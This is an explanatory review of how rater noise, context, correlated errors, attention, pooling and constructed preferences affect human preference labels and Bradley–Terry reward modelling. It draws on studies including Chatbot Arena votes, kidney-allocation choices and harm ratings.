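The researchers propose that people value a coin by how often it wins in remembered comparisons with the others. In one of their simulations, a coin worth 50 beats one worth 18 in 83% of comparisons but beats one worth 40 in only 62%, so a better third coin lowers the value of the best coin. The second-best coin also wins less often. Whether the gap between the top two widens or narrows depends on how often each pair comes to mind, which can differ from person to person. This rule was the best fit for more people than any rival, including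 divisive and range normalization.

### From rewards to written responses

The juice and coin experiments make it plausible that β or the reference point changes with history when people rate text, but they don't show that either does. The monkeys drank what they chose, and the coins had definite values that people learned within minutes. A rater receives neither response as a reward and has to read each one to judge its worth.

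The pace also differs. Suppose a rater spends two minutes on each pair. If the influence of a pair fades with a time constant of 60 seconds, only about 14% remains by the next pair, and adaptation would hardly matter. If the influence instead lasts for 24 judgements, as it did at the monkeys' pace, it would span 48 minutes of work. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the brain tracks real time, but their evidence is weak. Shuffling the pauses between trials significantly worsened the predictions for only one monkey, and most of those pauses were under a second.

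The prediction that carries over best is that raters should order the same test pairs more reliably after a batch of responses of similar quality than after a batch that mixes excellent responses with terrible ones. When the two responses in a pair are equally good, raters should still choose each about equally often. The size and duration of the effect would have to be measured in people reading text.

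### People who judged the same pair again

Shvets notes in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) that researchers measure raters' agreement with themselves far less often than their agreement with each other. In one of the larger studies to measure self-agreement, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description had eight features, including years on the waiting list, life years gained, child dependents and past violent crimes.

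Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the left–right positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They did so least when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. A fixed β can produce this pattern, because people choose more consistently when the utility gap is large. At β = 1, gaps of about 2.75 and 1.39 give rates of 6% and 20%.

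To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often two of these models would choose the same patient. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, as it would if utilities drifted, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12).

They then split the participants at the median on both measures, consistency of answers and consistency of the fitted models. This left 147 people who were stable on both and 153 who were unstable on both. A small neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points.

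That difference alone is weak evidence about whether values changed. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, no model can predict their answers to that pair with more than 80% accuracy, even if their values never change. Keswani and colleagues got more informative results when they trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. In the group that was unstable on both measures, errors grew significantly with distance from the training data in three of four cases, whereas constant noise would produce the same error at any distance.

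Drifting utilities would explain the increase, but so would people getting bored and answering more carelessly as the sessions went on. Using some answers from the late sessions to predict both the early answers and the other late ones could help to separate these explanations. The early answers would be harder to predict than the late ones if utilities drifted, and easier if people grew careless.

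The most stable participants also came to rely more over time on the one feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that mental fatigue may have led people to save effort, or that practice may have helped them settle on what they really thought. A developer would trust the earlier answers if fatigue were the cause and the later ones if practice were, but the choices look the same either way. Some people may also have had no firm opinion to begin with.

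*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides direct evidence on written responses, from a much smaller test. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal facts about the user. People could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

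| First judgement | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These rates count a judgement as repeated if the person preferred the same response again, even if "much better" had become "slightly better". Moving to "about the same" counts as a failure, so some failures may not be reversals. The 15-point difference between strong and weak preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, and probably more, because the 75 judgements came from only ten people. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish it.

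The ten text raters, with a 68% match rate, were roughly as consistent as the kidney participants were on their least stable scenarios. The 68% isn't directly comparable with the kidney study's 6–20% because the two studies measured different things. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 68%. We can't tell the cause of the inconsistency from either figure. In the text study, nobody repeated a pair on the same day, so we don't know how much of the inconsistency was already present within a session and how much developed over the three days.

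### States that many raters share

Tiredness that favours neither response has much the same effect on the reward model as a lower β. It does little harm to the ranking if spread evenly over all pairs, but if raters always compare long responses at the end of a shift, the reward model will underestimate the differences between them.

A state that pushes many raters in the same direction causes a different problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material could lead raters to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. The paper proposes a way to look for this effect but does not measure it.

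Their argument about averaging holds whatever the cause. If raters give a fraction f of labels in the altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, that response's overall share of choices rises by fδ. With their illustrative values, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model then scores the comforting response 0.12 higher. Under the training objective with penalty λ, this multiplies the response's odds by 1.27 at λ = 0.5 and by 3.3 at λ = 0.1.

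This shift remains however many labels the developer collects, whereas independent errors in both directions would average out and leave the share at 50%. The shift can also be hard to detect if raters who work together share moods. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with one label each and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the labels are only as informative as 48 independent ones. The standard error of the share rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, enough to hide a 3-point shift.

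They cite public evidence of psychological strain, mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and acknowledge little direct evidence about people who rank responses. To test the idea, they would check whether a rater's preferences drift within a session or after a run of sensitive prompts, and whether raters under the same conditions change together. Their most direct prediction is that the preference for comforting responses grows with exposure, but testing it requires records of individual raters that companies keep private.

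The proposed pilot study would compare responses to 200 prompts from three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available language model, to test whether the measures of comforting language are reliable. It would use no raters. Even a clear difference between the stages could come from the training data or method, so it would not show that the raters' state caused it.

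## How the pair being compared changes the noise

A rested rater with settled tastes can still find some pairs harder to compare than others. Two drafts that differ in one sentence may be easy to compare, while a poem and a legal memo of similar quality may leave the rater guessing. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms that would make β depend on the pair. In one, the rater misjudges similar options in similar ways, so the errors tend to cancel and the choice is less noisy (β is high). In the other, raters have limited attention and miss differences that take effort to notice, which seems to imply a low β for similar options.

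### Errors that cancel

In Thurstone's model, suppose the errors on A and B both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. The variance of the difference between them is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With normal errors, the rater picks A with probability Φ(gap / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))), so β is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ). A correlation of ρ = 0.96 between the two errors makes β five times as high as independent errors would. A rater in the mood for jokes will overrate two funny drafts by about the same amount, so the mood has little effect on which one they pick.

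The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic example of near-identical options in 1960, which Kruis, Maris and colleagues quote in *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019). A person can choose a recording of a Debussy quartet or either of two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. The person picks Debussy over either Beethoven with probability 3/5 and has no preference between the conductors. Luce's independence requirement keeps the odds between each pair the same when all three are on offer, so the odds are 3 : 2 : 2 and Debussy's share should drop to 3/7. Intuitively it should stay at 3/5, because adding a second conductor gives the person no reason to abandon Debussy. Kruis and colleagues report that comparable experiments have supported the intuition.

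Debreu's two Beethoven recordings are equally good, so a direct choice between them is 50/50 at any β. Suppose instead that F's recording is better than K's by 0.2, σ is 1, the two Beethoven errors have a correlation of 0.95, and Debussy's error is independent. If the person picks Debussy over K's recording 60% of the time, they pick it over F's 54.5% of the time. The product rule predicts from these figures that F beats K about 56% of the time. In a direct choice, F wins 73.6% of the time, because the person's appetite for Beethoven that evening affects both recordings equally.

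Economists often use the nested logit for such cases. It puts similar options into groups, or nests, and gives each nest a parameter λ between 0 and 1. When both options come from the same nest,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / λ))

so β is 1/λ. The same λ governs larger menus. If Debussy has a weight of 1.5 and each Beethoven alone has a weight of 1, the nest of two Beethovens has a weight of 2^λ. Debussy's share is then 1.5 / (1.5 + 2^λ), which is 3/7 at λ = 1 and approaches 3/5 as λ falls to zero.

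### Differences that are costly to notice

The attention account starts from a rater who wants to choose well but has to spend effort to find out which response is better. In the economic theory of rational inattention, the rater weighs the benefit of a better choice against a cost κ for each unit of information. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses this theory to motivate a simple formula for comparisons:

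log-odds of picking A over B = η + β × (true gap)

The true gap is the difference in value that the rater would find after considering everything relevant. β corresponds to 1/κ, so it is low when the evidence is hard to obtain. The default term, η, covers influences that don't depend on the true gap, such as a habit of picking the first response or the better-formatted one. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair. Xing treats the formula as an approximation because the theory yields it exactly only under special conditions.

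The formula separates two kinds of difficulty. A pair can be hard to compare because the responses have nearly the same value, or because one is much better but the difference takes work to find. For example, two medical answers may read equally well even though one contains a dangerous dose.

| Pair | True gap | β | Default | Raters who pick the better response | The same if β rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
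| Close | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Hidden | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 52.5% | 88.1% |
| Hidden, and the worse response looks more polished | 2 | 0.05 | −0.3 | 45.0% | 84.6% |

A developer who assumes β = 1 and no default estimates a gap of 0.1 for both of the first two pairs. More labels of the same kind would only confirm the 52.5%. Giving raters a fact-checking tool could reveal the difference, because it would raise β on the hidden pair but have little effect on the close one. Xing is most concerned about near-even splits on safety-relevant pairs, where a subtle flaw may matter a lot.

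A default can bias the learned reward even when β is constant. If raters add 0.3 to the log-odds of every polished response, the reward model learns that polish is worth 0.3. The labels still obey the product rule, so no test of the rule can detect this bias. When β or η varies less systematically between pairs, the rule generally fails, and the fitted ranking can be wrong even if most raters choose the better response in every pair.

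### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. It gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. Models from the same family often write alike, so the votes can be used to test for shared errors on a large scale. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024.

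Before looking at the votes, they labelled pairs of models as versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, other models from one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

log-odds = k × (difference in scores)

with k fixed at 1 for unrelated pairs and free to differ for each kind of relation. The multiplier k is therefore the sensitivity for related models relative to unrelated ones. Fixing the labels in advance was essential, because a separate k for every pair could fit almost any result.

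| Relation | Pairs | k, ties dropped (95% interval) | k, ties modelled as a third outcome | k, ties as half wins | k in newer votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The main estimates use the 1.14 million votes left after dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 other votes. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% win rate to 76%. For example, when two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 were compared, the larger model won 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while both models' results against the same opponents implied 60.3%. The three multipliers correspond to error correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20 if errors for unrelated models are independent, and to higher correlations if unrelated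 models also share some errors.

Bakshi and colleagues found similar results with a simpler check, which compared each pair's direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by votes against shared opponents. The direct log-odds rose with the implied log-odds at a slope of 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.28 for model versions, 1.23 for model sizes and 1.10 for models from one lab.

Timing could have confounded the result, because Arena shows a new model very often after launch, frequently against its predecessor. When the researchers gave every model a separate score each week, the multipliers hardly changed (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13). Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so a shared launch period doesn't explain the effect.

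The replication used about 136,000 votes on 53 newer models from April to July 2025. All three multipliers were again above 1, and they jointly differed from 1 (p = 0.004). But with the 50-vote minimum used in the main analysis, each multiplier's own interval reached or nearly reached 1. The newer data are therefore stronger evidence for the general effect than for the size of any single multiplier.

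Similar wording may explain much of the link between model family and sensitivity. In the newer votes, sensitivity was 1.12 times as high for each standard deviation increase in wording similarity, and family labels added almost no information once the statistical model included wording. In a set of votes from 2024 that included the answers, similarity in formatting predicted sensitivity better than wording did, and family labels still added information. In both sets, surface similarity was a better predictor than similarity of meaning. These are correlations, and models with a common origin may share other features that affect votes.

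The effect on the leaderboard is minor. Correcting for it moved no model by more than three places in the 2024 data, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The effect matters more to a lab testing whether a new version beats the old one. In votes held back from fitting, ordinary scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero. Bakshi and colleagues also applied the 2024 multipliers unchanged to the newer votes, but there was too little data to establish that this improved predictions of which model would win.

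### A search for cycles

Xing tested Arena votes against the product rule without choosing any special pairs. Under this rule, the log-odds around any loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, add up to zero. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C. The loop adds up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no set of scores fits all three results. The closest set, by least squares, gives gaps of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, each off by 1/3. The cyclic share is the sum of the squared misses divided by the sum of the squared log-odds, which here is (1/3)/3, or about 11%.

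The test began with 57,477 votes on 64 models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Sampling noise alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. The mean cyclic share in these datasets was 2.5%, and 5% of them exceeded 3.5%. The observed share was significantly higher (p = 0.008).

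This is good evidence that one score per model doesn't fit these votes exactly, although the misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise. The result also weakens to p = 0.06 on the same pairs when ties count as half wins, and it is no longer significant when sparsely compared pairs are included as well. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal because they pull every log-odds towards zero.

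Uneven attention would produce cycles, and so would errors that are more strongly correlated for some pairs than others, so the cycle test doesn't identify the cause. The largest cycles tended to involve related versions of Claude and GPT-4, which would fit the second explanation, but no single cycle stood out statistically. The two Arena studies also aren't fully independent, because they draw on the same platform.

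### Attention or shared errors?

Bakshi and colleagues argue that if attention is limited, votes between models that are hard to tell apart should be less decisive. They found the opposite, which counts against a simple version of the account in which similarity itself makes the difference harder to notice. But the attention formula doesn't specify which pairs have a low β. A reader of two nearly identical drafts can skip everything they share and concentrate on the one sentence that differs, so attention could make near-copies easier to compare.

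In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) assume that, for a fixed difference in value, options are easier to compare when they share more features or when one comes closer to being better in every respect. Measures based on these assumptions predicted errors and inconsistency in experiments where people chose between two options. A rater with limited attention might therefore compare two similar essays accurately but make more errors on two polished answers with a hidden factual difference.

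People found related models harder to separate, calling a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. But when they did pick a winner between related models, they picked the higher-scoring one more reliably than its score implied.

Shared errors can explain both findings if people call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold. The shared errors cancel, so more of the perceived differences fall below the threshold, and those above it favour the better model more often. Suppose two models are nearly equal and the threshold produces 35% ties when errors are independent. A correlation of about 0.38 between the errors then raises the tie rate to 44% and gives a multiplier of 1.37 among the remaining votes. These results match the Arena figures closely partly by luck, since real pairs are not all nearly equal, but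 they show that a single mechanism can produce both findings.

Attention could also produce this pattern. People who miss the difference may call a tie, while those who notice it vote firmly, so dropping the ties would remove the inattentive voters. If that were the whole explanation, counting ties as half wins should bring the multipliers to 1 or below, but they fall only to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. On balance, the Arena votes support shared errors over the idea that differences between near-copies are hard to notice. They provide little evidence about whether attention matters for other pairs.

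### Pooling people with different tastes

Arena pools votes from many people, and differences in their tastes, like differences in β between raters, can make some pairs look harder than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. With one shared set of utilities and a fixed β, the last figure would have to exceed 84%. KitKat and Fruit Snacks might be hard to compare, but the figures also fit a population in which nobody finds any pair hard, 39% always prefer Fruit Snacks to KitKat, the rest always prefer KitKat, and most people in both groups prefer KitKat to M&M's.

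Some choice patterns can still distinguish between the explanations. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) studies models in which choice depends on the utility gap divided by a distance between the options. Two examples are the nested logit and the model with correlated normal errors. In the second, the distance is the spread of the difference between the two errors. The distance acts as the noise in a comparison and obeys the triangle inequality, so the noise between A and C cannot exceed the noise between A and B plus the noise between B and C. This means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's share against C cannot be lower than both of the other shares.

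| A over B | B over C | A over C | Correlated errors | Uneven attention without defaults | People with different tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 58% | 61% | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

Uneven attention can produce the second pattern, since β for the A–C pair can be arbitrarily low, but differences in taste cannot. If everyone has a consistent ranking, at most 10% of people put B above A and at most 10% put C above B, so at least 80% put A above C. Si shows that the pattern remains impossible when individuals choose noisily, provided each person's noise depends only on their own utilities.

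The third pattern is a cycle of majorities, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce such a cycle. Attention without defaults cannot produce one, because the better option then always gets at least half the choices.

Si tested whether different tastes alone could explain the snack choices and the results of a second experiment, in which people judged the similarity of images. In both cases, different tastes explained the apparent violations well, and better than variation in difficulty did.

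### Pooling prompts

Pooling over prompts has similar effects. Suppose β is 1 on every prompt, and a new model is always 0.5 better than the old one. The old model is 2 better than an outsider on half the prompts and 2 worse on the rest, so it beats the outsider 50% of the time overall. The new model beats the outsider 92.4% of the time on the first half and 18.2% on the second, an average of 55.3%. The product rule predicts that the new model beats the old one 55.3% of the time, but it actually does so 62.2% of the time. An analyst would estimate a multiplier of 2.3 even though sensitivity never changed.

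When two members of the same family are compared, the family's strengths and weaknesses cancel, just as shared errors do. The same arithmetic applies if half of voters like the family's style and half dislike it.

Pooling can also make votes between relatives look less decisive. Suppose the new model is 1 better than the outsider on coding prompts and 0.5 worse on the rest, while the old model is 1 worse on coding and 0.5 better on the rest. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, votes comparing each model with the outsider imply that the new model beats the old one 60.7% of the time, but in direct votes it wins only 57.5%, a multiplier of about 0.7. Pooling can therefore produce a low multiplier without inattention, or a high one without shared errors within a single judgement.

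Bakshi and colleagues tried to control for this by sorting prompts into 20 topics and scoring each model separately on each topic. In the newer votes, the multipliers rose from 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. Broad topics therefore don't explain the effect, but prompts within a topic still differ widely, and most Arena prompts receive only one vote.

### Three answers at a time

The researchers next tested the nested logit's prediction for larger menus, with language models as judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four judges made 138,400 choices between two or three answers. Some menus held two answers from related models and one from an unrelated model, the outsider. In others, an answer from another unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related answers. Under Luce's requirement, the replacement should not change the odds between the outsider and the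 remaining related answer. If near-copies mainly take votes from each other, the outsider's odds against either related answer should be higher when both are present.

With all prompts pooled, the outsider's log-odds were 0.10 higher when both relatives were present (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), enough to turn an even split into 52.5% to 47.5%. For three equally good answers, the nested logit predicts a shift of 0.69 × (1 − λ). A shift of 0.10 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.86 and a multiplier of about 1.17, within the range of the Arena estimates. One judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, did not follow the pattern when the related models differed in size.

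The shift shrank to 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09) when the researchers compared choices within the same prompt, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Related models also tended to win on the same prompts. The correlation in their win shares was 0.35 for versions and 0.27 for sizes, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. Much of the pooled shift may therefore come from strengths that vary by prompt, as in the example of the new and old models.

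There is less human evidence on larger menus. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers side by side, ratings of related models' answers were more strongly correlated than ratings of unrelated models' answers. Shared errors would produce this pattern. But only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, clearly took votes from each other.

### From models to answers

A reward model scores a response to a particular prompt, whereas Arena scores a model across all prompts. In the example where pooling produced a multiplier of 2.3, a reward model with a fixed β of 1 would be correct on every prompt. Any part of the Arena effect that comes from mixing prompts therefore need not affect reward models. Differences between voters could still matter, because developers usually pool their raters. Errors that two similar answers share could also matter, because developers often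 ask raters to compare two samples from one model.

Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They let each summary have its own quality so that a model's uneven output would not be mistaken for a high multiplier. Comparisons between two summaries from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24) relative to comparisons between a human summary and a model's. But in separate analyses of the training and validation data, the multipliers were only 1.02 and 1.08, and both intervals included 1. In simulated data with a known answer, the method's errors were about half as large as the effect it was meant to detect.

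Two other findings from the summary data fit the simple attention account better than they fit shared errors. Among pairs of model-written summaries, labelers were less sensitive when the summaries were more similar in meaning, the reverse of the Arena pattern. Labelers were also less confident about two summaries from the same model than the estimated gap in quality would predict. Bakshi and colleagues nevertheless regard the test as inconclusive. We don't yet know whether raters are more or less sensitive when they compare two similar answers to one prompt.

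## Whether a stable utility lies beneath the answers

The explanations so far assume that a rater has a utility for each response, even if noise obscures it or earlier judgements change it. Decades of research suggest that people often have no such value ready. When someone asks, they build an answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and a different question may bring up different ones. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference.

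### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet (the P bet) had the higher probability of winning and the other (the $ bet) offered more money. People chose a bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who had chosen the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet.

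Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. For example, an 80% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of $16 both pay $3.20 on average. Someone who adjusts only 80% of the way from the prize to that average will price the first bet at $3.36 and the second at $5.76, but may still choose the first because it is much more likely to pay. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found such reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino too.

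Ordinary noise also produces some reversals. Suppose a person chooses the P bet 80% of the time but, because pricing is noisier, prices it higher only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the person chooses the P bet and prices the $ bet higher 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4), and does the opposite 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6). A single ranking with more noise in one task can therefore produce lopsided reversals. Reversals rule out a single ranking only if most choices favour the P bet and most prices favour the $ bet, because noise that is equally likely to push in either direction cannot move a share across 50%. Even then, the person's choices may reveal a stable utility that pricing distorts.

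People's judgements of AI responses also depend on whether they rate each response or compare two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of individual responses on a scale of 1 to 7 and, independently, comparisons of the same responses in pairs. In 58% of 500 human comparisons, the result differed from the order implied by the ratings.

That figure includes mismatches that involve a tie. If two responses both get a 6 and a rater then prefers one of them, the answers don't match, but nobody has reversed a preference. People also disagreed with each other. One person's comparison matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one side called a tie. The mismatched pairs were closer in perceived quality than the others, as we would expect if the mismatches came from noise. But Bansal and colleagues also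 describe people who rated denser responses higher while favouring accuracy when they compared responses directly, which suggests that the two methods draw attention to different qualities.

The evaluation method also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained system's win rate was 11.2 points above the original model's, and the ratings-trained system's was 5.3 points above. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained system led the original model by 4 points and the ratings-trained system led it by 5.

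### Wording and missing opinions

In a framing effect, the wording of a question changes the answer even though the information stays the same. In the classic example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in existing feedback data.

Ghafouri and colleagues took one of their datasets from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning.

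| Request in both prompts | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app prompts, many people changed their scores a lot, but the changes nearly cancelled out, which looks like noise. The reactor prompts are better evidence that wording affects scores, because the average fell by 15 points. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. But some raters may have thought the second less dangerous, since the first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms" and the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so we don't know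 how often scores would differ by 30 points with no change in wording.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly correlated with their earlier answers. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, later researchers concluded that people with no opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the distribution of answers changes greatly when surveys offer "I don't know" as an option.

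Researchers looking for non-attitudes in feedback data found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of side-by-side ratings, in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

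The 25 out of 44 doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the sample included only inconsistent cases. The classification also depended partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes. A stable utility with a shifting reference point could also produce different scores for the same greeting, because PRISM participants usually saw several answers at once, and a plain greeting may look good next to one set of answers and poor next to another.

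### The argument and its premises

The case against a stable utility has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Labels vary with features that should not matter, such as the wording of a question or the method of answering.
2. A label that measured a stable utility would not vary in this way.
3. Therefore, some labels do not measure a stable utility.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise depends on someone deciding which features should not matter. That is easy when a survival rate and a mortality rate describe the same outcome, but the wording of a response is part of what a rater judges. A kinder sentence may be better even if it conveys the same facts. The first premise also needs a baseline, because some answers will change even when a person sees exactly the same thing twice.

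The second premise is too strong as stated. A stable utility can still produce varying labels if choices are noisy, and varying choice shares if the noise depends on context. A tendency to default to the first response can even push A's share below 50% when A has the higher utility. But a stable utility does rule out a change in the majority answer when any such defaults are the same in both contexts.

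People may also have stable utilities for different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater could answer the same way every time, so repeating questions would not reveal that they interpret the word differently. These labels measure a stable utility, but not always the one the developer intended.

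The conclusion is therefore plausible for some labels, but this evidence doesn't show that it holds for most. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences probably lie behind many comparisons in which one response is clearly better, but they are more concerned about political, moral and emotional questions. Even on harm judgements, Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted people's ratings significantly better when adapted to each person, which would be hard to explain if the ratings were random. Part of the improvement could come from individual habits, such as giving high numbers to everything, but those habits are also stable.

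### What a 75% preference can mean

Defenders of the standard model can reply that it does not require people to give the same answer every time. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the model treats this as a weak preference, with a utility gap of log 3, or about 1.1, at β = 1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to read a constructed preference, but they object that the same 75% can arise in other ways, which the model does not distinguish.

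The table gives three possibilities, assuming that half the labels come from each of two equivalent wordings and that people don't remember their earlier answers.

| Source of the 75% | A's share, first wording | A's share, second wording | One person's answers match, same wording | One person's answers match, different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone weakly prefers A | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
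| Everyone picks A under the first wording and guesses under the second | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Half of raters always prefer A and half have no opinion | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A developer who pools the labels estimates a gap of 1.1 in every case. In the first case, this estimate is correct for each rater. In the second, it is wrong for both wordings. If all the labels came from the first wording, the reward model would learn an overwhelming preference that disappears under the second. In the third case, half the raters have a stronger preference than the estimate, and the other half have none.

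A more flexible noise model could represent all three cases. A person with no opinion on a pair behaves as if β were 0 for that pair, and a term for each wording could account for answers that depend on how the question is phrased. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the cases still need different treatment, because a developer should discard or down-weight a non-attitude but might improve the question when the answer depends on its wording. The extra terms help only if the dataset records the wording and includes repeated judgements.

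Random answers from people with no opinion only pull the two responses' scores closer together. People with no opinion do more harm when they follow a rule, such as picking the longer or more polished response, because the reward model learns that rule.

### Removing the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings to test whether inconsistent raters change the overall results. They report that removing these raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the mean rating by 13.2 points. Both figures need correcting, and it would also be wrong to infer that these raters contradicted themselves on the same question.

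The researchers had no repeated prompts to work with. They grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and for each person and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the person's ratings

They used sets of the same size for both variances, so a ratio of 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. "Inconsistent" raters were those above the median.

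This measure can penalise careful judgement. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to extremely harmful. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity, and a rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variance is 1,000. If random sets of that rater's scores have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 1.25, so the rater appears less consistent than chance. Another rater who scores all five at 90 gets a ratio of 0.

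People whose ratio was below the median gave higher harm ratings than those above it, by 13.19 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. But raters who rate nearly every item in a harmful theme close to 100 have little room to vary, so strictness could lower the ratio. Filtering on the ratio might then remove people with more lenient values instead of people without values.

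The 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

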